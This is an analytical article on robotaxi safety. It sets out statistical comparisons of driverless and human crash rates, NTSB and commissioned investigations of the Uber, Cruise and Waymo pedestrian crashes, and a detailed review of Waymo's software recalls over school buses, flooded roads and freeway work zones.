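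No one died in the ADS crashes in the IIHS study. This is limited evidence of safety because fatal crashes are rare for human drivers too. Human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, they would be expected to have 1.1 fatal crashes in the 50 million miles Waymo drove.

If fatal crashes occur independently, a fleet as deadly as human drivers, with 1.1 fatal crashes expected, would have had a 33% chance (*e*^(−1.1)) of having none. A fleet 2.7 times as deadly would still have had a 5% chance. To show at the usual 95% level that its cars cause fewer fatal crashes than human drivers do, Waymo would have needed about 136 million miles without a death.

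It has since driven that far, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. On 19 January 2025, a driver at high speed hit a Waymo that had stopped for a red light in San Francisco, causing a six-car pile-up in which one person died, according to an article reposted on SegmentFault. Waymo blamed human drivers for the collision, NBC Bay Area reported. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Another vehicle then struck him and drove off, and he died, according to Boing Boing's *waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in tempe arizona* (2025). On 7 August 2026, an SUV in Dallas hit a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo, and he died, Ardary reported in *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* (2026).

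Dallas is not among the five areas in Waymo's data, which leaves at least two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. The human rate from the IIHS study would predict about six over that distance. If the true rates were equal, two or fewer would still happen about 6% of the time, so the evidence now leans in Waymo's favour but doesn't settle the matter. Waymo says it lacks the mileage for a separate comparison of fatalities. None of the three accounts describes a Waymo driving into someone unprompted, but counts of fatal involvements include every death regardless of fault, for both robotaxis and human drivers.

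### Failures that have become scarce

Over the 50 million miles in the IIHS study, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle twice in two-vehicle crashes serious enough to report. Human drivers would have done so about 22 times. Waymo's cars also had 4 single-vehicle crashes, compared with an expected 27 for human drivers. In Waymo's newest data, they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with a benchmark of 404. Cars that often failed to see the vehicle in front, misjudged their stopping distance or drifted off the road could not have had so few crashes. Such errors may still occur, but they now seldom end in a serious crash.

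Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 more, someone hit it from another direction. In the crashes where Waymo's driving may have contributed, the car had usually stopped in the wrong place or for too long.

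Crash rates can miss mistakes by a driverless car that cause other vehicles to crash. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not equipped for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV driver steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo, because police data on human drivers also leave out untouched vehicles. The rule is the same for both, but it leaves out more of the harm caused by a fleet that tends to stop in awkward places. The comparison would have excluded this crash anyway, because it happened on a freeway.

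The rates also can't be applied to freeways, snow or companies that don't publish their mileage. And they miss dangerous driving that hurts nobody. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were out, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and none of the six passes counts as a crash.

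## What investigations of single crashes found

Investigators reconstruct single crashes from sensor logs, video, company messages and interviews to learn why a particular car hit someone, which crash rates don't show. The NTSB, an independent federal agency, does this to find causes and recommend changes, not to assign legal blame. NHTSA can open a defect investigation, and companies sometimes commission their own reviews. In each of the three crashes below, an automated car hit a pedestrian. It helps to separate what the ADS got wrong, what its designers had chosen, and what the company failed to do.

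### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The ADS was driving at about 44 mph, with a safety driver at the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

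| Seconds before impact | ADS classified her as | Path the ADS predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the SUV's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and along the left lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
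| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path |

The sensors had detected her in good time, but the ADS never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for jaywalkers. Each time the classification changed, the software also discarded her earlier positions, though a few of them would have shown that she was walking across the road. It then treated her as stationary or assumed that she would follow the lane as a vehicle or bicycle normally does.

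The ADS detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it didn't brake. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. To avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms, Uber had the software suppress braking for the first second of an emergency, without warning the safety driver, while it checked the hazard and searched for another path. After that second, the ADS would brake at its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. It no longer could, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. It hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

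Even without the delay, a rough calculation puts the impact speed at about 35 mph if braking had begun at 1.2 seconds and built up at 5 m/s³. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

The Volvo's own emergency braking would probably have done much better, but Uber's ADS switched it off while driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors. Uber solved both compatibility problems after the crash.

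Uber's design relied on the safety driver to deal with emergencies. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB found that her view of the pedestrian was never blocked, and that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been watching the road. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

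But the NTSB also blamed Uber's weak safety culture. In autumn 2017, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It seldom checked the cabin videos, and investigators found no sign that it had ever reviewed this driver's. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its training course used motorized dummies to prepare drivers for jaywalkers, but its software made no allowance for them.

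Uber's earlier crashes gave little warning of this one. In 33 of the 37 previous crashes and incidents with the ADS driving, another vehicle had hit the test car. The ADS had not hit a pedestrian in any of them.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal passed in front of an empty Cruise taxi and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan hit her there and threw her into the taxi's path. Cruise (2024) published two reviews that it had commissioned, a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent and an account of the company's conduct by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined them into one sequence:

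| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event | Taxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk, and the ADS soon predicts that she will cross its lane | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The ADS commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The taxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
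| 1.78 | The taxi stops with her underneath | 0 |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

The reviewers disagree about the first impact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Koopman objects that the taxi sped up by 8 mph while she was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. He also points out that Exponent keeps switching between comparing the taxi to a capable machine, an immature one and an ordinary person.

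Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided the woman entirely by braking 0.78 seconds before impact, the moment she landed in the lane. A car that waited for her to land would have had no time to react, but the Nissan had hit her in full view of the taxi's cameras more than two seconds earlier. These figures are hard to reconcile with Exponent's statement that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the automated driving system had reacted to the Nissan's impact. The system had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision between them, but it checked only whether either would get in the taxi's way.

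There is much less dispute about the dragging. Exponent traced it to two errors:

1. Just before impact, the car's lidar sensors could see little of the woman except one raised leg. The ADS therefore had the wrong position for her and recorded a collision with the side of the car instead of the front. For a frontal collision with a person, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed put. For a side collision, it was programmed to stop in the outermost lane.
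2. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its stored map had the lane's edge mislabelled, so the ADS moved forward to look for a better place.

The woman's legs remained visible to a side camera throughout. The ADS detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them. The car stopped because its wheels were turning at different speeds; the ADS had still not recognized that someone was underneath. Exponent found that no hardware or software malfunction had contributed, and that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

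Cruise designed the taxi to pull over after a collision, which gets a damaged car out of traffic. Koopman suggests that public criticism of Cruise vehicles for blocking streets may have made this more attractive to the company. The taxi began pulling over a twentieth of a second after stopping, and it was already moving when remote assistance staff connected, within five seconds of the impact. Requiring the car to wait for a person's approval after hitting anyone could have prevented the dragging, even with both technical errors.

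Cruise recalled the software in November. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* lists the collision detection subsystem as the component involved. According to NHTSA, the recall covered 950 driverless systems, with software dating back to October 2021, and Cruise estimated that all of them had the defect.

### What Cruise told the authorities

Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise called emergency services, although the remote staff had seen the collision on video. A bystander did call them. Cruise at first classified the crash as minor.

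By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. The company's representatives met NHTSA, the DMV and the mayor's office that day and played, or tried to play, the full video over faulty internet connections. They did not mention the dragging but waited for officials to ask about it. They did discuss it in meetings with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments, where the video played properly. Journalists saw only a clip that left the dragging out.

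Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, which first appeared in the 30-day report. Until then, the federal record omitted the failure that led to the recall and described a collision that another driver had started.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise acknowledged that the omission was part of the reason. The chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

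Quinn Emanuel blamed Cruise's poor leadership and adversarial attitude towards regulators, but found no proof that the company had meant to mislead them. That finding needs some caution because the firm worked for Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024), a law professor, also observed that the review describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

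### Santa Monica, January 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left onto 24th Street, according to *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* in the Santa Monica Daily Press. The girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The car braked and hit her at less than 6 mph, according to McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026).

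The child had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. The NTSB found that a remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911 and only later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. This response was much better than Cruise's, although it was also easier to establish where the child was.

No investigator had identified a technical fault or an organizational failure when the NTSB published its preliminary account on 3 March. The open question is how carefully the car should be designed to drive near a school. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the document that opened its investigation, notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The agency is examining whether the car drove with appropriate caution, whether it keeps to speed limits around schools, and what it did after the impact.

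Waymo has said the car was travelling at about 17 mph. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* points out that the school-zone limit is 15 mph. That limit may not have applied at the crash site, which was about 40 feet past a zone boundary.

Waymo also said that, according to its own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The claim is plausible if the human driver was also going 17 mph. If both cars brake at 7 m/s², a driver who starts braking only about 0.3 seconds later than the Waymo would hit her at 14 mph instead of 6. Exponent assumed in its analysis of the Cruise crash that people take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect, so a computer could easily be 0.3 seconds faster.

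The assumption about the starting speed matters more. A car's speed *v* after braking from speed *u* at a constant rate *a* over distance *d* is given by:

*v² = u² − 2ad*

For the Waymo, with speeds in mph, 2*ad* was at least 17² − 6² = 253. Stopping from 15 mph requires only 15² = 225, so the Waymo would have stopped before reaching her if it had been going 2 mph slower and had braked equally hard from the same point. A human driver going 12 mph who reacted 0.3 seconds later would also have stopped in time.

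Waymo's comparison therefore concerns how quickly a person would have reacted, whereas NHTSA is asking whether the car should have been going that fast. To test Waymo's claim, outsiders would need the car's speed and braking data, the time at which the child became visible, and the model's assumptions about human reactions. They would also need to know how fast careful drivers pass that school at drop-off time, which anyone could measure from the roadside.

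### Later serious crashes

Robotaxis have since been involved in other crashes with serious injuries. In July 2026, a car in Los Angeles hit a woman pushing a cart across the street, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* reports that one of the Waymo's riders also went to hospital and that the cause was under investigation.

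The same month in Miami Beach, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then struck a stationary Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. In September, an SUV in Los Angeles drove at high speed against traffic and hit a Waymo head-on, The Machine Record reports.

Other drivers appear to have started all three crashes. But the detailed accounts come largely from Waymo's own reports to NHTSA, and Cruise's early reports on the San Francisco crash also said another driver had started it. Only the sensor data would show whether the Waymos could have reacted sooner. The NTSB is also investigating the school bus incident in Austin.

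### Mechanism and frequency

An investigation of one crash can establish a mechanism with much more certainty than hundreds of short crash reports can. Investigators can also test a suspected cause by changing it. Uber reran the Tempe crash in simulation with its software from September 2018. Uber said the new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. But Uber had changed several things at once, so the simulation didn't show how much each change contributed.

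Ranking a crash's causes is partly a matter of judgment. In Tempe, an attentive safety driver or Volvo's own braking system would probably have saved the woman, and software that kept track of her earlier positions might have too. The NTSB put the driver's inattention first and listed Uber's failures as contributing factors. Exponent said that the San Francisco crash was too complex for a single root cause. A database that allows only one cause per crash would omit most of what these investigations found.

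These investigations don't show how often the failures they identified occur. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers routinely encountered jaywalkers, but the NTSB's account doesn't include a count of the times the software lost track of someone who then crossed safely. Cruise estimated that all 950 systems had the defect, but this isn't a failure rate, because the defect caused harm only in particular circumstances.

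The San Francisco crash was the first time a Cruise vehicle injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. At the usual 95% confidence level, one such event in five million miles is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million miles.

Investigators also tend to pick crashes that hurt someone or attract attention, so the crashes they study are not typical. All three investigations above concerned pedestrians, but in Espeland's count, driverless cars hit gate arms more often than they hit pedestrians.

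## What recall filings reveal about software defects

A recall filing, unlike a crash investigation, can describe a failure before anyone is hurt, because a manufacturer has to report a safety defect whether or not it has caused a crash. A robotaxi company owns its cars, so it can often finish updating their software before it files. The company's engineers can see logs and code that outsiders can't, but the filings are short and the company chooses the wording.

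### The school bus recall

In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm (a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus). In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too soon.

Waymo explained the cause of the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. Its ADS already had features to keep the car from impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicted other road users' intentions. After the release, the ADS sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car to clear the road.

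The rule about priority vehicles had not caused this problem before, presumably because the older prediction software seldom classified a stopped school bus as needing the car to move. The new prediction method may even have been better on average. A researcher sorting failures by function could label this one as prediction, because that software changed, or as planning, because the bad decision was made there, but either label alone would omit half of the explanation.

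The sequence below combines Waymo's chronology with NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the federal investigation; NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025); and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet receives the August release |
| 22 September | A Waymo slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on, the first event that Waymo later traced to the defect |
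| 25 September | The first of 12 citations |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October | Waymo's engineers look into a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on an urgent update outside the normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | All 3,067 affected cars receive the update |
| 14 November | The last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
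| 3 December | NHTSA sends Waymo formal questions |
| 5 December | Waymo announces the recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files it |

NHTSA started from a media report about a single incident in Atlanta, also on 22 September. A Waymo came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped bus and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. This may be the first event in Waymo's chronology, although NHTSA says the car stopped and Waymo says it only slowed.

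NHTSA correctly inferred from this one incident that there had very probably been others, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. At that rate, they drove about 14 million miles during the seven weeks in which the 12 citations occurred, or about 1.2 million miles per citation. But miles are a poor measure of exposure here, and the filing doesn't include the more useful denominator, the number of times a Waymo met a stopped school bus. Citations also count only the violations that somebody recorded and acted on.

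None of the incidents was a collision, so they don't appear in crash reports or crash rates. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. That comparison is relevant to how much danger the defect added, but the behaviour is a defect however often humans do the same. Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had it. A software release had introduced the mistake across the whole fleet, and a single update was supposed to remove it.

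### Violations after the repair

When it announced the recall, Waymo said it believed its recent updates were sufficient, and it declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios. But the Austin school district kept recording violations with cameras on its buses. It had counted 20 by early January, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026), and 23 by the time the NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026). Districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo to stop offering rides while children were travelling to and from school.

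Totals of school bus violations can differ because they may count camera recordings, tickets or events with a known software cause. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) gives 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, including one in which a Waymo stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo's 12 citations cover only incidents that it traced to the defect.

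At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a bus before any other vehicle did, according to the NTSB, but passed it after a remote assistant gave a wrong answer. The rule about impeding priority vehicles seems to have played no part. If the ADS had itself detected the flashing lights, a design that kept the car stopped until they went off, regardless of the assistant's answer, would have prevented the violation. Two days later, another Waymo passed a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB has not announced a cause for either incident.

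On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a repair was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that quotes the agency's document, reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the repair. NHTSA keeps the total confidential. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

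The two periods differ greatly in length, so a majority of violations after the repair does not by itself show that the repair failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the repair, and there were roughly 35 weeks of school between then and the query. If the weekly number of violations had not changed, about 80% would have come after the repair, because that period made up 35 of the 44 weeks. Even if the repair had eliminated 70% of violations, a slight majority would have come in the later period, since 35 × 0.3 is 10.5, which is more than 9.

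Waymo's defence makes the first few months look worse, though. If violations stopped when citations did, nearly all of the later ones happened between mid-November and March, in about 15 weeks of school. There were more violations in that period than in the nine weeks before the repair, so the weekly number must have averaged more than about 60% of its earlier level. That would mean the November update solved less than half of the problem and some later change did more. Citations are only a rough guide to violations, so this isn't a finding, but it is a reason for NHTSA to ask for the dates of the violations.

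### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit detected water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but kept going. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo said the defect might cause its cars to slow but not stop for a flooded lane they had detected on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

This is the only incident in the filing, and Waymo decided on a recall four days after it. One incident can be enough for a recall when the sensors have worked. A car that detects dangerous water and drives into it is probably following its design, which the whole fleet shares, whereas a single failure to detect a puddle may be bad luck.

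Waymo didn't have a software repair ready. On the day of the incident, it used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive, so that they would be less likely to encounter a flooded high-speed road. This interim remedy narrowed the cars' operational design domain but did not change how they respond to water. NHTSA told Waymo that the company had not yet supplied a final remedy and would have to amend its report.

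The restrictions depend on predicting which areas will flood. About two weeks after the recall filing, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026), a San Francisco news site.

### Freeway work zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to Parks's *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* The next spring, its cars drove into closed work zones 13 times, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

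Six of the incidents were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars drove past signs marking a freeway ramp as closed and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' ability to identify closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

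Twelve of the 13 incidents happened on two days. Cars with identical software tend to make the same mistake at the same cones, one after another, until someone at the company intervenes, whereas human drivers misread a closure more or less independently and may notice what happened to the driver ahead. The software therefore failed in fewer than 13 separate situations, although workers were at risk 13 times.

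SFist quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger whose Waymo sped up to freeway speed among construction trucks that week while police chased it. According to SFist, a second video Slade posted showed that a remote operator had taken over the car before this began. Waymo responded that its vehicles safely pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, they would have passed through about 380,000 zones between the first incident and the last, or about 29,000 for each of the 13 incidents. But Waymo's figure doesn't separate freeways from city streets, where most of its driving takes place, and the 13 incidents include only those on freeways. The failure rate in freeway construction zones must therefore have been higher, perhaps much higher.

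The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA's letter acknowledging it, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Press reports rounded this to about 4,000. In its original June filing, Waymo only outlined the repair, which consisted of software to keep cars out of work zones and detect when a car was inside one, plus new operating procedures. The amended filing of 2 July adds that the software recognizes work zones better, gives them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that has entered a zone. Cars began to receive the update on 16 June and returned to freeways from 25 June.

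The amendment did not clarify the cause. In both versions, Waymo gives two reasons, joined by "and/or": the cars put too much weight on avoiding other dangers on the freeway, and they didn't recognize the work zone. These are different failures, because in the first the car may have detected the lane closure and entered anyway when its software rated something else on the road as more dangerous. Waymo's engineers needed to distinguish the two to write the repair, but readers can't tell from the filing how many of the 13 incidents involved each. Waymo also left the form's separate field for the cause of the defect blank, as it did in its filings on school buses and floods.

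### Closed lanes, police signals and California's freeway ban

Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after the summer repair. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), which draws on Waymo's next recall filing, reports eight cases between 1 October and 6 November 2026. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software so that its cars would encounter closed lanes less often. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed with cones for construction.

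The day after that, a Waymo tried to overtake police running a rolling roadblock, in which patrol cars slow all the traffic behind them. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The California DMV cited this incident and three entries into construction zones near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to The Machine Record. The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred the cars from the state's freeways in mid-November.

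Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide on 18 November. Its fleet was then limited to local roads and minor state highways, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*. The next day, Waymo filed two recalls. One covered closed freeway lanes, for which its only fix so far was to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from those incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

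The lack of injuries doesn't prove the DMV wrong, because a car may enter an empty work zone one time and one with a crew in it the next. The 24 known entries since April (13 in spring and 11 in autumn) led to no collisions, but they are too few to rule out a collision rate as high as about 12% per entry at the usual 95% confidence level. The DMV had to decide whether to wait for better evidence while people were working in these zones.

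The other November recall concerned intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand, and it followed a collision. According to Claims Journal, the Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals, so the car apparently moved once it could no longer see the person who had stopped it. The Uber test car in Tempe also acted without information it had held seconds earlier, because its software discarded the positions of the woman it was about to hit, though the two systems had little else in common. Waymo finished the repair on 6 November, before filing the recall.

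Press figures for the size of these recalls conflict. Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles for each, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record mentions a report of 3,871, but this is exactly the figure for the earlier recall in June, so that report may have copied it.

### Recalls before the school bus case

Parks counts the work-zone recall as Waymo's sixth, which makes the two in November its seventh and eighth. The first three involved cars hitting objects, mostly at low speed.

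In December 2023, two Waymos in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle across two lanes, and the cars predicted its path wrongly because it pointed in a different direction from the tow truck. In May 2024, an empty Waymo hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley. The software had given the pole too low a "damage score", its estimate of how bad a collision would be, and the stored map lacked the hard edge of the roadway. Waymo's May 2025 recall dealt with gates, chains and similar thin barriers, which also recur in the federal crash reports.

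Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox filed a recall the same month over a prediction error. One of its robotaxis in Las Vegas predicted that a car coming out of a driveway would pull into the robotaxi's lane, and steered accordingly. The other driver stopped instead, and the robotaxi could not avoid a collision. The ADS had detected the other car, as Waymo's had detected the pickup, but predicted the car's path incorrectly.

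### Old weaknesses and new faults

For each recall, the manufacturer states which software had the defect. Those dates help to separate regressions from weaknesses that were there all along.

| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway work zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| Start of affected period | 20 August 2025 | 17 March 2022 | 17 March 2022 |
| End of affected period | 5 November 2025 | 20 April 2026 | 19 May 2026 |
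| Incidents in the filing | 12 citations and one earlier event | 1 | 13 |
| First listed incident to filing | 79 days | 16 days | 62 days |

The school bus defect is a clear regression, because it began with one release and lasted 11 weeks. The other two defects go back four years, but they had done little visible harm because the cars rarely met the conditions that exposed them. Waymo's freeway service was five months old when the first work-zone incident in the filing occurred. The filing doesn't prove that the expansion onto freeways caused the incidents, but the cars couldn't have entered closed freeway lanes without it.

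A company can look for regressions by replaying situations that its cars used to handle and comparing the new software with the old. The August release would have failed such a test if the test had included stopped school buses in enough numbers and positions to trigger the new prediction method's error. Replay helps much less with an old weakness in a new setting, because there is no earlier success to compare with and there may be few recordings. To find that kind of weakness, the company has to anticipate situations such as ramp closures before its cars start using ramps.

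Expansion to faster roads also makes some existing driving behavior more dangerous. Slowing down without stopping may be a reasonable response to a shallow puddle on a 25 mph street, where the car has time to change course, but on a 40 mph road the same response can carry it into deep water.

### Two reasonable rules, one bad decision

Several of these defects involved a choice between two sensible aims. A car should stay out of a bus's way but also wait for a school bus that is unloading children, and it should avoid freeway hazards but also stay out of closed lanes. Cruise's taxi in San Francisco followed a rule to leave the traffic lane after a collision, when it should have stayed where it was. The weighing was more explicit in the utility pole case, because the software gave the pole too low a score.

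Testing one rule at a time would miss such failures. A car could pass a hundred tests of making way for buses and a hundred of stopping for flashing lights, and still fail when one vehicle requires both. An ADS with *n* rules has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of rules, so 50 rules would make 1,225 pairs, each of which might conflict only in certain traffic. Conflicts are harder to enumerate in modern driving software, which relies heavily on learned models and doesn't consist of a neat list of rules.

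Repairs of this kind also change how the software weighs competing priorities. Waymo's school bus update stopped the ADS from prioritizing moving over staying stopped when a school bus shows its signals. The work-zone update gave construction zones more weight relative to other freeway hazards. Either change could go too far. For example, a car waiting for a school bus might stay in the path of an ambulance. Nothing in the filings suggests that this has happened, but an engineer who tests only for the original failure wouldn't detect it.

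### Things that are not on the map

Cones, closed ramps, floodwater, an officer's raised hand and a chain across a driveway also all temporarily change what a road user can legally or safely do at a place that was open an hour earlier. A detailed stored map helps a driverless car with permanent features such as kerbs and traffic lights, but it can mislead the car about temporary ones because it still shows an open lane.

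Waymo's repairs support this reading. It changed its maps to address floods and gave its cars better advance information about planned construction closures. These measures work only when somebody knows of a change early enough to pass it on. The car must also recognize changes itself, such as an officer stepping into an intersection or cones that a crew has moved since the last update.

Almost all the evidence for this pattern comes from Waymo, which drives the most, has the most incidents to report, and may also file more readily than other companies. Its recalls show what can go wrong with its approach at large scale, but they don't establish that cars that rely less on stored maps would do better at a closed ramp. Tesla's robotaxis have also hit a chain.

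### Repairs that do not hold

Waymo tried three times in 2026 to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes. In April it improved its information about closures, in June it introduced new software, and on 6 November it issued another update. Incidents followed each attempt. The school bus repair has a similar history.

One explanation is that engineers fix the cause they have found, while the public sees only the outcome, which may have several causes. The November 2025 update dealt with cars that moved to get out of a bus's way, but it could not stop a remote assistant from misreading the bus's signals. Similarly, the cars in Phoenix missed ramp signs that announced planned work, while those in the Bay Area drove between cones. Better information about planned closures might have prevented the Phoenix entries but not the Bay Area ones. According to the filing, Waymo validated its school bus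 update before sending it out, so its tests may have covered the cause it knew about and missed the others.

The June repair seems to have helped for a while, judging by the dates of the freeway incidents. In spring, incidents occurred on three days between 11 April and 18 May, or about one day in every 13. Wilkins and Rivers mention none between 25 June, when freeway driving resumed, and 1 October. If incident days had kept occurring at random at the spring rate, the expected number in those 14 weeks would have been seven or eight, and the chance of none would have been less than one in a thousand. This calculation assumes that the filing's list is complete and that the cars met about as many closures in summer as in spring.

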